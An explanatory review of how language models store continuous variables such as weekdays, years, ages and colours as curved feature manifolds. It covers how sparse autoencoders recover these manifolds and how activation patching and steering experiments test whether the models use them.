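# Feature manifolds in sparse autoencoders: how continuous variables are stored as curves and recovered from sparse features

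## What a sparse autoencoder does and what a feature manifold is

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in a neural network's internal state where position corresponds to the value of a continuous property of the input, such as the day of the week, the year or a temperature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to break a larger network's internal state into simpler parts. SAEs are an awkward fit for feature manifolds because they build everything out of straight directions, and the manifolds are usually curved. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into variables and operations on them.

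### Activations, directions and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a list of numbers called an activation. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta). The residual stream is the activation that is passed from layer to layer. Each layer takes it as input and adds its own result to it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added.

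Individual coordinates of this vector rarely have a meaning. Researchers usually assume instead that directions in the vector's space are meaningful, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) states the hypothesis in the form that most later work builds on. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and each feature i has its own direction wᵢ. The activation is the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. The activation is linear in these strengths, but the strengths themselves may be complicated nonlinear functions of the text. Most features are absent at any one position, so most of the strengths are zero and the sum is sparse.

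A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably tracks far more properties of text than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks, including one in which five features had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at oblique angles. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature now looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can filter out small amounts of noise.

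### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If a network stores its features this way, nobody can read them off the coordinates. An SAE instead learns their directions from a large sample of activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and researchers have since scaled the method to millions of units.

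An SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

Each entry of z is the activation value of one latent, the basic unit of an SAE (some papers say "feature" or "atom"). A latent has its own row of the matrix W, and the dot product of that row with x measures how far the activation points in the latent's preferred direction. The bias b sets how large that product must be before the latent becomes active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

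x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write as

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S on how much of z is active, weighted by λ. Because there are many more latents than dimensions, the same activation has infinitely many exact decompositions, and without a sparsity penalty the choice among them would be arbitrary.

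Latent values cannot go below zero, so a latent can add its direction but never subtract it. Decoder directions commonly have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction, by halving every latent value and doubling every direction. The encoder computes all latent values in a single pass, whereas older sparse coding methods search for a good combination for each input.

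The common variants differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. The standard version uses an L1 penalty on the sum of all latent values, which pushes weak ones to zero. TopK drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, an average of k per activation, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and penalizes the number of latents above their thresholds. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the latents in nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. They use the sparsity rule of one of the other designs, often BatchTopK.

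In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained all five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their smaller SAEs have 32,768 latents, eight for every dimension of the activation. With k = 64, a TopK SAE of that size uses about 0.2% of its latents to describe each activation.

### Features that have a value

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that a network's state is a sparse sum of representations. They accept the second claim but dispute the first.

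A direction can store only one number, its strength. That is enough for a feature such as "this text is in Arabic", which is either absent or present to some degree. But a mention of a weekday varies in two ways: how strong it is and which day it names. Suppose a network stored the day as a length along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. A half-strength Thursday would then be identical to a full-strength Tuesday, and Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday, even though the two days are adjacent in the week.

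Giving each day of the week its own direction solves the first problem but not the second. If all seven directions are nearly perpendicular, as they tend to be in superposition, then Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Friday, and the geometry doesn't encode the order of the days.

A circle handles both. Take two perpendicular unit directions u and v, number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and let day j have the angle θ = 2πj/7. The weekday's contribution to the activation is then

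ρ(cos θ · u + sin θ · v),

in which the angle tells which day it is and ρ, the distance from the origin, tells how strongly the weekday is present. Adjacent days are about 51° apart, including Sunday and Monday. The cosine similarity of their directions (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) is 0.62, which is a long way from "almost perpendicular". Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* uses circular arrangements of weekdays to make this point: where directions lie relative to one another carries information, and superposition by itself has no account of it.

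Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write the general case in the same form in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. Each active feature contributes a unit vector multiplied by a strength, and the unit vector varies with the feature's value within the feature's own subspace. If the unit vector never varies, this reduces to the ordinary hypothesis. They also define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. The set may have a single member (a feature that is only present or absent), or it may be an interval, a circle or the leaves of a tree. If each value has its own unit vector, and the vector changes continuously with the value, then the shape in activation space matches the set of values up to stretching and bending, so an interval becomes a curve with two ends and a circle becomes a closed loop.

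The stretching and bending can be considerable, and a perfect circle is an idealisation. When Modell and colleagues plotted weekday representations from Mistral 7B (an open language model) in three dimensions, the loop looked round from above but also curved up and down.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

That weaving is why we distinguish two kinds of dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of values needed to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it.

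A straight segment has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 1. A circle also has intrinsic dimension 1, since an angle locates any point on it, but its coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ) span a plane, so its embedding dimension is 2. A helix is shaped like a spring and has coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ, αθ). The first two trace a circle while the third changes steadily. One number still locates any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but the embedding dimension is 3. A helix suits a variable that both repeats and advances, such as the calendar year, whose final digit repeats every ten years. A one-dimensional curve can also bend through ten or twenty dimensions.

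The embedding dimension matters most for an SAE because it sets how many independent decoder directions are needed to span the curve's subspace. Bhalla and colleagues also distinguish embedding dimension from intrinsic dimension when choosing the shapes for their synthetic tests. If the weekday circle can also shrink towards the origin as the strength ρ falls, the points fill a disc, which has intrinsic dimension 2 but lies in the same plane as the circle.

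### From a toy model to a sum of manifolds

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, but it never appeared. Chris Olah and Josh Batson described the first experiment, a toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. It addressed a puzzle from image models. The orientation of a curved line is an angle, which two neurons could store as a sine and a cosine, but earlier work had found around ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations.

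Olah and Batson spaced many features evenly around a circle and trained a small autoencoder to compress and restore them. Each data point had a random angle θ and a magnitude m. The feature at angle φ took the value m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ was at most π/2, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network must distinguish positions, because when ℓ is small, only features in a narrow arc respond to a given point. As they varied ℓ, they saw the continuous ring break up into discrete pieces, an effect they named "emergent discretization", and they wondered whether this might be what people mean by a feature. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the discretization at the smallest length scale was a failure of optimisation.

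In July 2024, Olah responded to an early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues with a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much deeper and kept only that. A feature behaves linearly if the network combines it with others by addition and expresses its intensity by scaling. Multidimensional features can meet both conditions, but the scaling condition restricts their geometry. Every point on the manifold defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, the whole shape shrinks to the origin as intensity falls, and any change of meaning is a change of angle. This also explains why so much of the evidence for the older hypothesis still holds. A probe trained to detect Tuesday still finds a direction,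 Tuesday's ray, but that ray is one of infinitely many, none of which has special status.

There are two proposed criteria for counting a manifold, as a continuous family of rays, as one feature rather than many. Olah tentatively suggested continuity. If the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for one multidimensional feature rather than seven related ones. Engels and colleagues offer a statistical criterion. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as with dog breeds that each have their own axis. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate determines the other up to its sign, and at most points neither is zero. The two criteria can disagree, since seven evenly spaced points with nothing between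 them would fail Olah's test but could still be irreducible.

Bhalla and colleagues turn the resulting picture into a formal model, the additive mixture of manifolds. The network has a large stock of manifolds M₁, …, Mₘ, of which a small set S is active on any given input, and the activation is

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the i in S,

where mᵢ is a point on manifold Mᵢ and fᵢ places that point in activation space. On the word "Tuesday" in a diary entry from 1987, x might be the sum of a point on the weekday loop, a point on the curve for years and a few plain directions for things like language and genre. Those plain directions are manifolds too, of the simplest kind: when every Mᵢ is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition carries over as well, and occurs once the embedding dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the activation. Three thousand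 circles would need 6,000 dimensions and have 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so their planes would have to overlap.

Feature manifolds are hard to recover because each activation is a sum of points from several of them. Older methods for finding subspaces in data assume that each data point lies on one manifold and try to sort the points into groups. Activations can't be sorted this way, so a method has to group directions instead.

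How well real networks fit this model is uncertain, and Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that they fit it. They adopt the model because it allows exact definitions and controlled tests. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope". In mathematics, a smooth manifold must look like flat space of a fixed dimension around every point, with no corners, branches or gaps. Researchers actually observe a cloud of activations that seems to lie near something curved and low-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues take the strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real representations satisfy it. For example, the seven clusters of points for the weekdays fit a seven-sided polygon, which has corners, about as well as they fit a circle.

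## Which variables models store on curves, and why training produces them

Most pictures of feature manifolds are made with the same procedure. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, took the sentence "They are … years old.", filled in 99 different ages, ran each version through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19. This gives 99 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points are then plotted using principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts their average, finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first two or three directions become the axes of the plot.

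Keeping the sentence fixed matters as much as the PCA. Each activation is a sum of many features, but those for language, grammar and topic contribute about the same amount to every version of the sentence, so subtracting the average removes most of them and leaves mostly the effect of the age. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) used the same method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with sentences such as "The month of the year is January". Engels and colleagues instead isolated the variable by keeping only the part of each activation that a few related SAE latents contribute.

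Numbers are more complicated. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for sine and cosine functions of a number. They found 28 neurons in several clusters, with each cluster handling a different period. A circle with a period of ten, for instance, would store a number's last digit.

| Variable | Shape | Model and layer | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
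| Day of the week | Circle | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Template and PCA, 420 prompts | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Day of the week, month | Loop that also bends in a third dimension | Mistral 7B, layer 8 | SAE latents and PCA | Modell and colleagues |
| Month | Circle | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Template and PCA | Karkada and colleagues |
| Date in the year | Loop | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, output | PCA | Modell and colleagues |
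| Year | Helix | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Template and PCA, 199 prompts | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Year, 1900–1999 | Open curve | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | SAE latents and PCA | Modell and colleagues |
| Year, 1700–2020 | Open curve with ripples | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Template and PCA | Karkada and colleagues |
| Number | Circles with several periods | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | Probes for sines and cosines | Feucht and colleagues |
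| Temperature | Line | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Template and PCA, 150 prompts | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Age | Line | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Template and PCA, 99 prompts | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Colour | Bowl (paraboloid) | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Template and PCA, about 900 prompts | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Colour | Loop of hues | text-embedding-3-large, output | PCA | Modell and colleagues |

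Models store cyclic variables as closed loops and open-ended variables as curves with two ends, though the details vary between models. Llama 3.1 8B stores colour as a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as a second dimension. The prompts contained only hexadecimal colour codes, so the model had to compute the hue from them. In the same experiments, geographical coordinates, grouped by country, formed a branching tree rather than a curve.

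Some of the shape may come from how years are written. Gemma 2 2B tokenizes a year digit by digit, and Karkada and colleagues found that its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another because the years end in the same digits. Shared digits could also partly explain a helix with a turn every ten years.

### Distances along the manifold

A continuous match between values and unit vectors settles whether a manifold is a loop or an open curve, but not the distances along it, which could be stretched in one place and compressed in another. Modell and colleagues therefore add a second assumption. Write φ(z) for the unit vector that belongs to value z, and d(z, z′) for the distance between two values. For values that are close together, they assume

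cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g is a smooth function that slopes downwards at zero. In words, nearby values have similar vectors, and how similar depends only on how far apart the values are.

Their main result is that lengths on the manifold then match lengths in the feature, up to a choice of unit:

length of a path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the same path through the feature's values.

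The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step d, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is about −2g′(0)d² and the distance is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. This factor is the same for every small step, so the length of a whole path, which is the sum of its small steps, is multiplied by it too.

On an ideal weekday circle of radius one, neighboring days are 2π/7, or about 0.90, apart along the circle. Thursday is three days from Monday, and the path from Monday to Thursday along the circle is exactly three times as long as the path to Tuesday. The straight line to Thursday is only about 2.2 times as long as the one to Tuesday, because it cuts across the circle. Reading conceptual distance off the activations therefore requires measuring along the curve.

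Modell and colleagues also suggest why a network would bend a line through more dimensions than it needs. Layers begin by taking linear projections of their input, and a projection of a straight line can only rise or fall steadily. If years were stored on a straight line, a projection could separate years after 1950 from years before, but it couldn't peak in the 1950s. Adding a coordinate that varies with the square of the year makes that peak possible. With more bends, the next layer can get more functions of the value from linear projections.

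They tested the theory on years, dates and colours. They couldn't observe the manifold directly, so they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured path lengths through the resulting network. For GPT-2's years, the order along the curve was almost perfectly chronological (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were farther apart than the calendar predicted. They then replaced each year by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The correlation between path lengths along the curve and distances on this new scale rose to 0.99. On that scale, a year at the end of the twentieth century is about six times as long as a year at the beginning. For dates, ordinary calendar distance gave a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weak.

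The logarithmic scale is plausible, since a model trained on web text presumably needs finer distinctions among recent years. But it was chosen after the simpler scale had failed, and for any smooth curve of finite length, using position along the curve as the scale makes the distances fit perfectly. The distances therefore test the theory only when the scale is fixed beforehand, as it was for the dates. The text embeddings also had to be reduced to their first few principal components before the distances looked right, and Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components were just noise.

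### From word counts to sines and cosines

Karkada and colleagues trace the similarities to how often pairs of words appear near each other in the training text. They prove their results for word embeddings such as word2vec, an older and much simpler kind of model that learns one fixed vector for each word.

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The theory uses the matrix

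Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance and negative when they do so less often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns the largest eigenvectors of M, meaning the lists of numbers that M merely rescales when it multiplies them. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of every word's vector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue (the rescaling factor).

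Now take the twelve months and suppose that M depends only on the interval between two months. January and March then have the same entry as June and August, or December and February. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(s) for the entry of two months that are s apart. If M multiplies the list cos(2πj/12), the result for month i is

Σₛ C(s) cos(2π(i − s)/12) = [Σₛ C(s) cos(2πs/12)] × cos(2πi/12).

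To get from left to right, expand the cosine of the difference into a product of cosines plus a product of sines. The sine terms cancel, because going s months forwards and s months backwards gives the same C but sines of opposite sign. What comes out is the original list times a constant, λ₁, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is another, with the same λ₁. Together they place month i at

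√(λ₁/6) × (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)),

and twelve such points lie evenly spaced on a circle.

The calculation works equally well for waves with two, three or more cycles a year, so the full curve is a stack of circles that the months go round at different speeds. Their sizes depend on how C falls off with the interval. In Wikipedia it falls off roughly exponentially, and for many evenly spaced values the wave with n cycles then has amplitude

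aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ is larger the more slowly co-occurrence declines. Slow waves come out largest, which is why the first two principal components show a plain circle. On this formula, though, the twice-a-year wave is always at least half as large as the yearly one. It bends the circle into a saddle, and that accounts for the up-and-down weave in three-dimensional plots of months.

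Years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 have neighbours on one side only. The components are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. The slowest wave moves roughly in one direction from 1700 to 2020, and the next rises and falls once. Plotting these two against each other gives an arch, and faster waves add ripples to it.

Karkada and colleagues checked the theory on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. Month pairs followed the exponential pattern closely, except for pairs of a month with itself. The trained embeddings had the predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes, but their absolute sizes were usually off. The curve for years has visible kinks at the two world wars, where the assumption fails because Wikipedia has much more text about those years than about others. In Gemma 2 2B, the months again form a circle. "May" is out of place when it stands alone,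 because it is also a verb, but it moves towards its proper position when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

Another experiment suggests that the circle doesn't depend only on how often the month names occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues overwrote every month–month entry in M with the value expected by chance and trained 1,000-dimensional embeddings on the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year affects a large part of the matrix, and replacing 144 of its 625 million entries changes little. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

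The two theories are nearly compatible. If the entries of M depend only on the interval between months, then so do the cosine similarities of the month vectors, which is close to what Modell and colleagues assume. But an exponential has a sharp peak at zero, so similarity initially drops in proportion to the distance rather than its square, and a curve containing all the waves would be so jagged that its length would be infinite. Leaving out the fast waves makes the curve smooth, which may be why the text embeddings gave clean distances only after PCA had reduced them to a few components.

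A more serious limit is that the proofs don't cover the new vector a language model computes for each word in each context. The theory therefore doesn't yet explain the observed match with Gemma 2 2B.

### Circles from lack of room and circles from a task

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also find that the month circle comes from co-occurrence, but in their experiments it depends on how many dimensions the network has available. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in short stretches of Wikipedia text and trained a small autoencoder to compress these lists and restore them. With 1,000 dimensions, it arranged the months in a circle. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of one helped to restore the other. The overlap between features therefore carries useful information here, whereas the usual account of superposition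 treats it as noise that the network has to filter out.

This arrangement also requires smaller weights overall. Storing 10,000 words in separate directions requires weights whose squares add up to about 10,000, whereas projecting them onto a shared 1,000-dimensional subspace requires a total of only about 1,000. Training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, therefore favours sharing. When Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions, this incentive weakened and the months' directions moved closer to right angles with each other, well before the Roman numerals lost their order. In a test with twelve artificial features, the features formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, formed opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and each had a separate dimension when it had twelve.

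In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, the circle appears at full dimension. The training objectives explain the difference. Word embeddings are trained to reproduce the co-occurrence matrix, which contains the circle, while the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct individual words and uses their correlations only to save space. A language model is trained on a third objective, predicting the next token, so how extra capacity affects its circles remains an open question.

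Such shapes can also form without correlated words. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. No pair appeared twice, so the network had no correlations to exploit, yet it learned a map. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Keeping only the directions in the network's activations that encoded the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22%. A network trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) gave similar results, with circles in place of the map.

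Prieto and colleagues separate presence-coding features from value-coding ones. Twelve presence-coding features each detect one month, and they lie in a circle because of the words that appear near month names in text. A value-coding feature stores the number itself, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, because the task requires it. PCA can produce the same circle in both cases. Llama 3.1 8B may use both kinds of feature for months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues found circles at the input, but also found that the model does its calendar arithmetic by ordinary base-10 addition and converts the result back to a circle only in late layers.

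### Positions in space as separate zones

Position in physical space ought to be an even better candidate for a smooth manifold than variables in text, because text has a finite vocabulary. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a manifold in Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional objects. In this study, the network describes each object with 4,096 vectors, one for each point sampled from the object. The points are spread fairly evenly through space, and three numbers would be enough to locate any of them.

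Miao and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents on the vectors of 53,000 objects, using an average of eight latents per vector. Most latents responded to position along a single axis, but instead of increasing steadily along it, they were active in one stripe of space, or in several stripes at intervals, and inactive elsewhere. When the researchers gradually removed latent 313, which responds mainly to points at one end of the z-axis, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere without passing through the space in between. Replacing latent 363 with latent 426 moved parts from one zone to another with their local form intact. Across 848,000 gradual removals, the reconstruction error tended to follow an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rapidly.

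Miao and colleagues conclude that the network approximates a set of discrete states, and they suggest that training explains this. The update to a feature's direction is proportional to how strongly the feature is present, so the network should learn features that are either strongly present or absent faster than ones that take every value in between.

The stripes alone are weak evidence of discrete states. An SAE can cut a continuous curve into local pieces, so its latents can switch on and off even when the underlying vectors change smoothly. The network also receives the points through a positional encoding, typically a set of sines and cosines at several frequencies, which could produce repeated stripes without any discrete states. The jumps are stronger evidence because they appear in the reconstructed object and not just in the SAE. But removing a latent can also produce a vector unlike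 any the decoder received in training, and the decoder's output might jump there even if it changes smoothly across real positions.

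## Testing whether models use the curves

A curve in a PCA plot shows that activations contain information about a variable, but later layers may not use that information. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 placed the numbers from 0 to 100 along a U-shaped curve that had no causal role. GPT-2 also arranges weekdays and months in circles, yet it can hardly do arithmetic with either.

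Researchers test whether a network uses something by changing it and observing the output. The standard method is activation patching. Researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Friday is". They copy one activation from the Friday run into the Monday run, at the same layer and token, and let the later layers run as usual. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the copied activation contained the day that the network was using.

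Copying a whole activation replaces everything in it, so it can't isolate the effect of a circle. A test of the circle has to change only the activation's position in the circle's plane.

### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues ran this test with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Seven days and seven intervals gave 49 weekday problems, and twelve months and twelve intervals gave 144 month problems. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. But the two larger models failed at the same sums when the prompt used plain modular arithmetic, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

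To fit the circle, the researchers took the activations at the starting day or month token and reduced them to their five largest principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to two dimensions that placed each day or month as close as possible to its position on a unit circle.

To change Monday to Friday, they took Friday's point on this ideal circle, using only the label and no activation from any prompt about Friday, and mapped it back into activation space. They also set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, because a model may store the day in several places and a leftover copy of "Monday" could interfere. Later layers could then get the day from that activation only through its position on the circle.

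The researchers measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They subtracted the new answer's logit from the original answer's, so a negative result means the model now prefers the new answer. They paired each problem with every other possible starting value, which made 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. For comparison, they also tried replacing the whole activation with the one from the other prompt, replacing only its five largest components, and replacing all of it with the average.

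In early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components, but that comparison is biased towards the circle because the five-component replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any copies of the old day. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

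At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for weekdays was −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. Engels and colleagues then repeated the test in a plane found by clustering SAE latents. The effect was a little smaller at layer 8 (−2.01) but carried over better to other layers. When they applied the layer-8 circle to layer 6, the ordinary version had almost no effect (0.029), while the SAE version still gave −2.32. A circle fitted to 49 prompts at one layer may depend on quirks of those activations that don't affect the SAE plane.

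In a further experiment at layer 5 of Mistral, the researchers moved the point off the circle. They tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the radius, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. The top-ranked day followed the angle, which fits Olah's condition that a change of meaning is a change of angle. It also means that a point well inside the circle can still represent a day.

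These results are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add two days by rotating the point. A model could read its input from a circle and then compute the answer another way, such as the base-10 addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Values between the days

A model could still represent the weekdays as seven separate items that happen to lie in a ring. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases that should fall between the days, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", for each day of the week. They projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane in which the unmodified weekdays form a ring. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

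This supports a continuous notion of time, and it passes Olah's proposed test for a single multidimensional feature. But the evidence is again only a plot, and nobody moved an activation to "late on Monday" to check whether the model behaved as if it were late on Monday.

Bhalla and colleagues intervened on Llama 3.1 8B at points between values. They averaged the activations for each value to get a centroid, then moved the model's activation gradually from one centroid to another. As the activation moved from Wednesday to Thursday, the next-token probabilities changed smoothly. The same happened when the model had to name the colour for a hexadecimal code or describe a temperature in words. They conclude that the manifold influences the model's behaviour and doesn't just appear in the plot.

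However, we can't tell from smooth changes between neighbouring values whether the curve matters, because the straight line and the curve between neighbours are nearly the same path. On an ideal weekday circle of radius one, the point halfway along the straight line from Wednesday to Thursday is 0.90 from the centre, only 0.10 inside the circle. Temperature lies close to a straight line in this model, so its two paths nearly coincide however long the step is.

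Distinguishing the curved path from the straight one requires distant endpoints. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, while the curve goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. An experiment should use the same endpoints, layer and number of steps for both paths, and replace the same part of the activation. If the model uses the curve, its answers should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the curved path and be less orderly, or less like normal answers, on the straight one.

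### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made most of this comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Steering means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the usual method, linear steering, moves them along a straight line. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday.

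They took activations from layer 28, near the end of the model, at the last token, just before the model answers. They grouped these activations by correct answer, averaged each group in the space of the 64 largest principal components, and drew a smooth curve called a spline through the averages. They then drew a second curve through the model's output distributions. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and a little to Thursday and Saturday, so the output distributions also form a loop in weekday order.

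Distances along the activation curve closely match distances along the output curve. For ages, their correlation with output-curve distances was above 0.99, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances between activations.

For the steering test, the researchers moved activations from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. At each step they measured how far the output p was from the closest distribution q on the output curve, using

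−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Adding this up along the path gives a score for how far the model's answers stray from its usual ones.

In a reverse test, the researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. They started the search on the straight line between the endpoints, then measured how closely the resulting activation path fit the activation curve, using R² (1 is a perfect fit).

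| Task | Correlation with output distances: curve / straight line | Straying from usual outputs: curve / straight line | Fit to the activation curve: path found by search / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

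Straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far as curved ones. Probability moved from each day to the next in order along the curved paths, but tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours along the straight ones, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight paths, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes had more probability than any single day.

Some of the jumping would occur even on a perfect circle where only the angle mattered. The straight line from Monday to Thursday still passes through the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday, but the angle changes fastest near the centre, so the angles closest to those two days take up two-thirds of the arc and only about 29% of the line. The probability on unrelated tokens is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that the middle of the line is a bad place for an activation to be.

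The comparison also has a confound. On the curved path, the researchers changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, but on the straight path they replaced the entire activation. The straight path therefore also lost any information from the prompt that was stored outside those components, and we can't tell how much of the factor of 2.8 comes from that loss. Drawing the straight line within the same 64 dimensions would fix this.

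A second problem is that the spline passes through every average by construction. Steering from Monday to Thursday along it means inserting the average Tuesday activation and then the average Wednesday activation, so the model is expected to answer Tuesday and then Wednesday. For weekdays, the output curve is also interpolated between the seven averages, so what counts as a normal answer there is partly an assumption. It would be useful to also test a path made of straight segments from each average to the next. If it did as well as the spline, the benefit would come from visiting the intermediate days and not from the exact shape of the curve between them.

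The reverse test is less vulnerable to the confound because it kept the rest of each prompt's activation unchanged. The search started on a straight line and moved towards the curve, even though many different activations could in principle produce the same output and it could have stayed near the line. When the variable was age, however, the fit was only 0.47.

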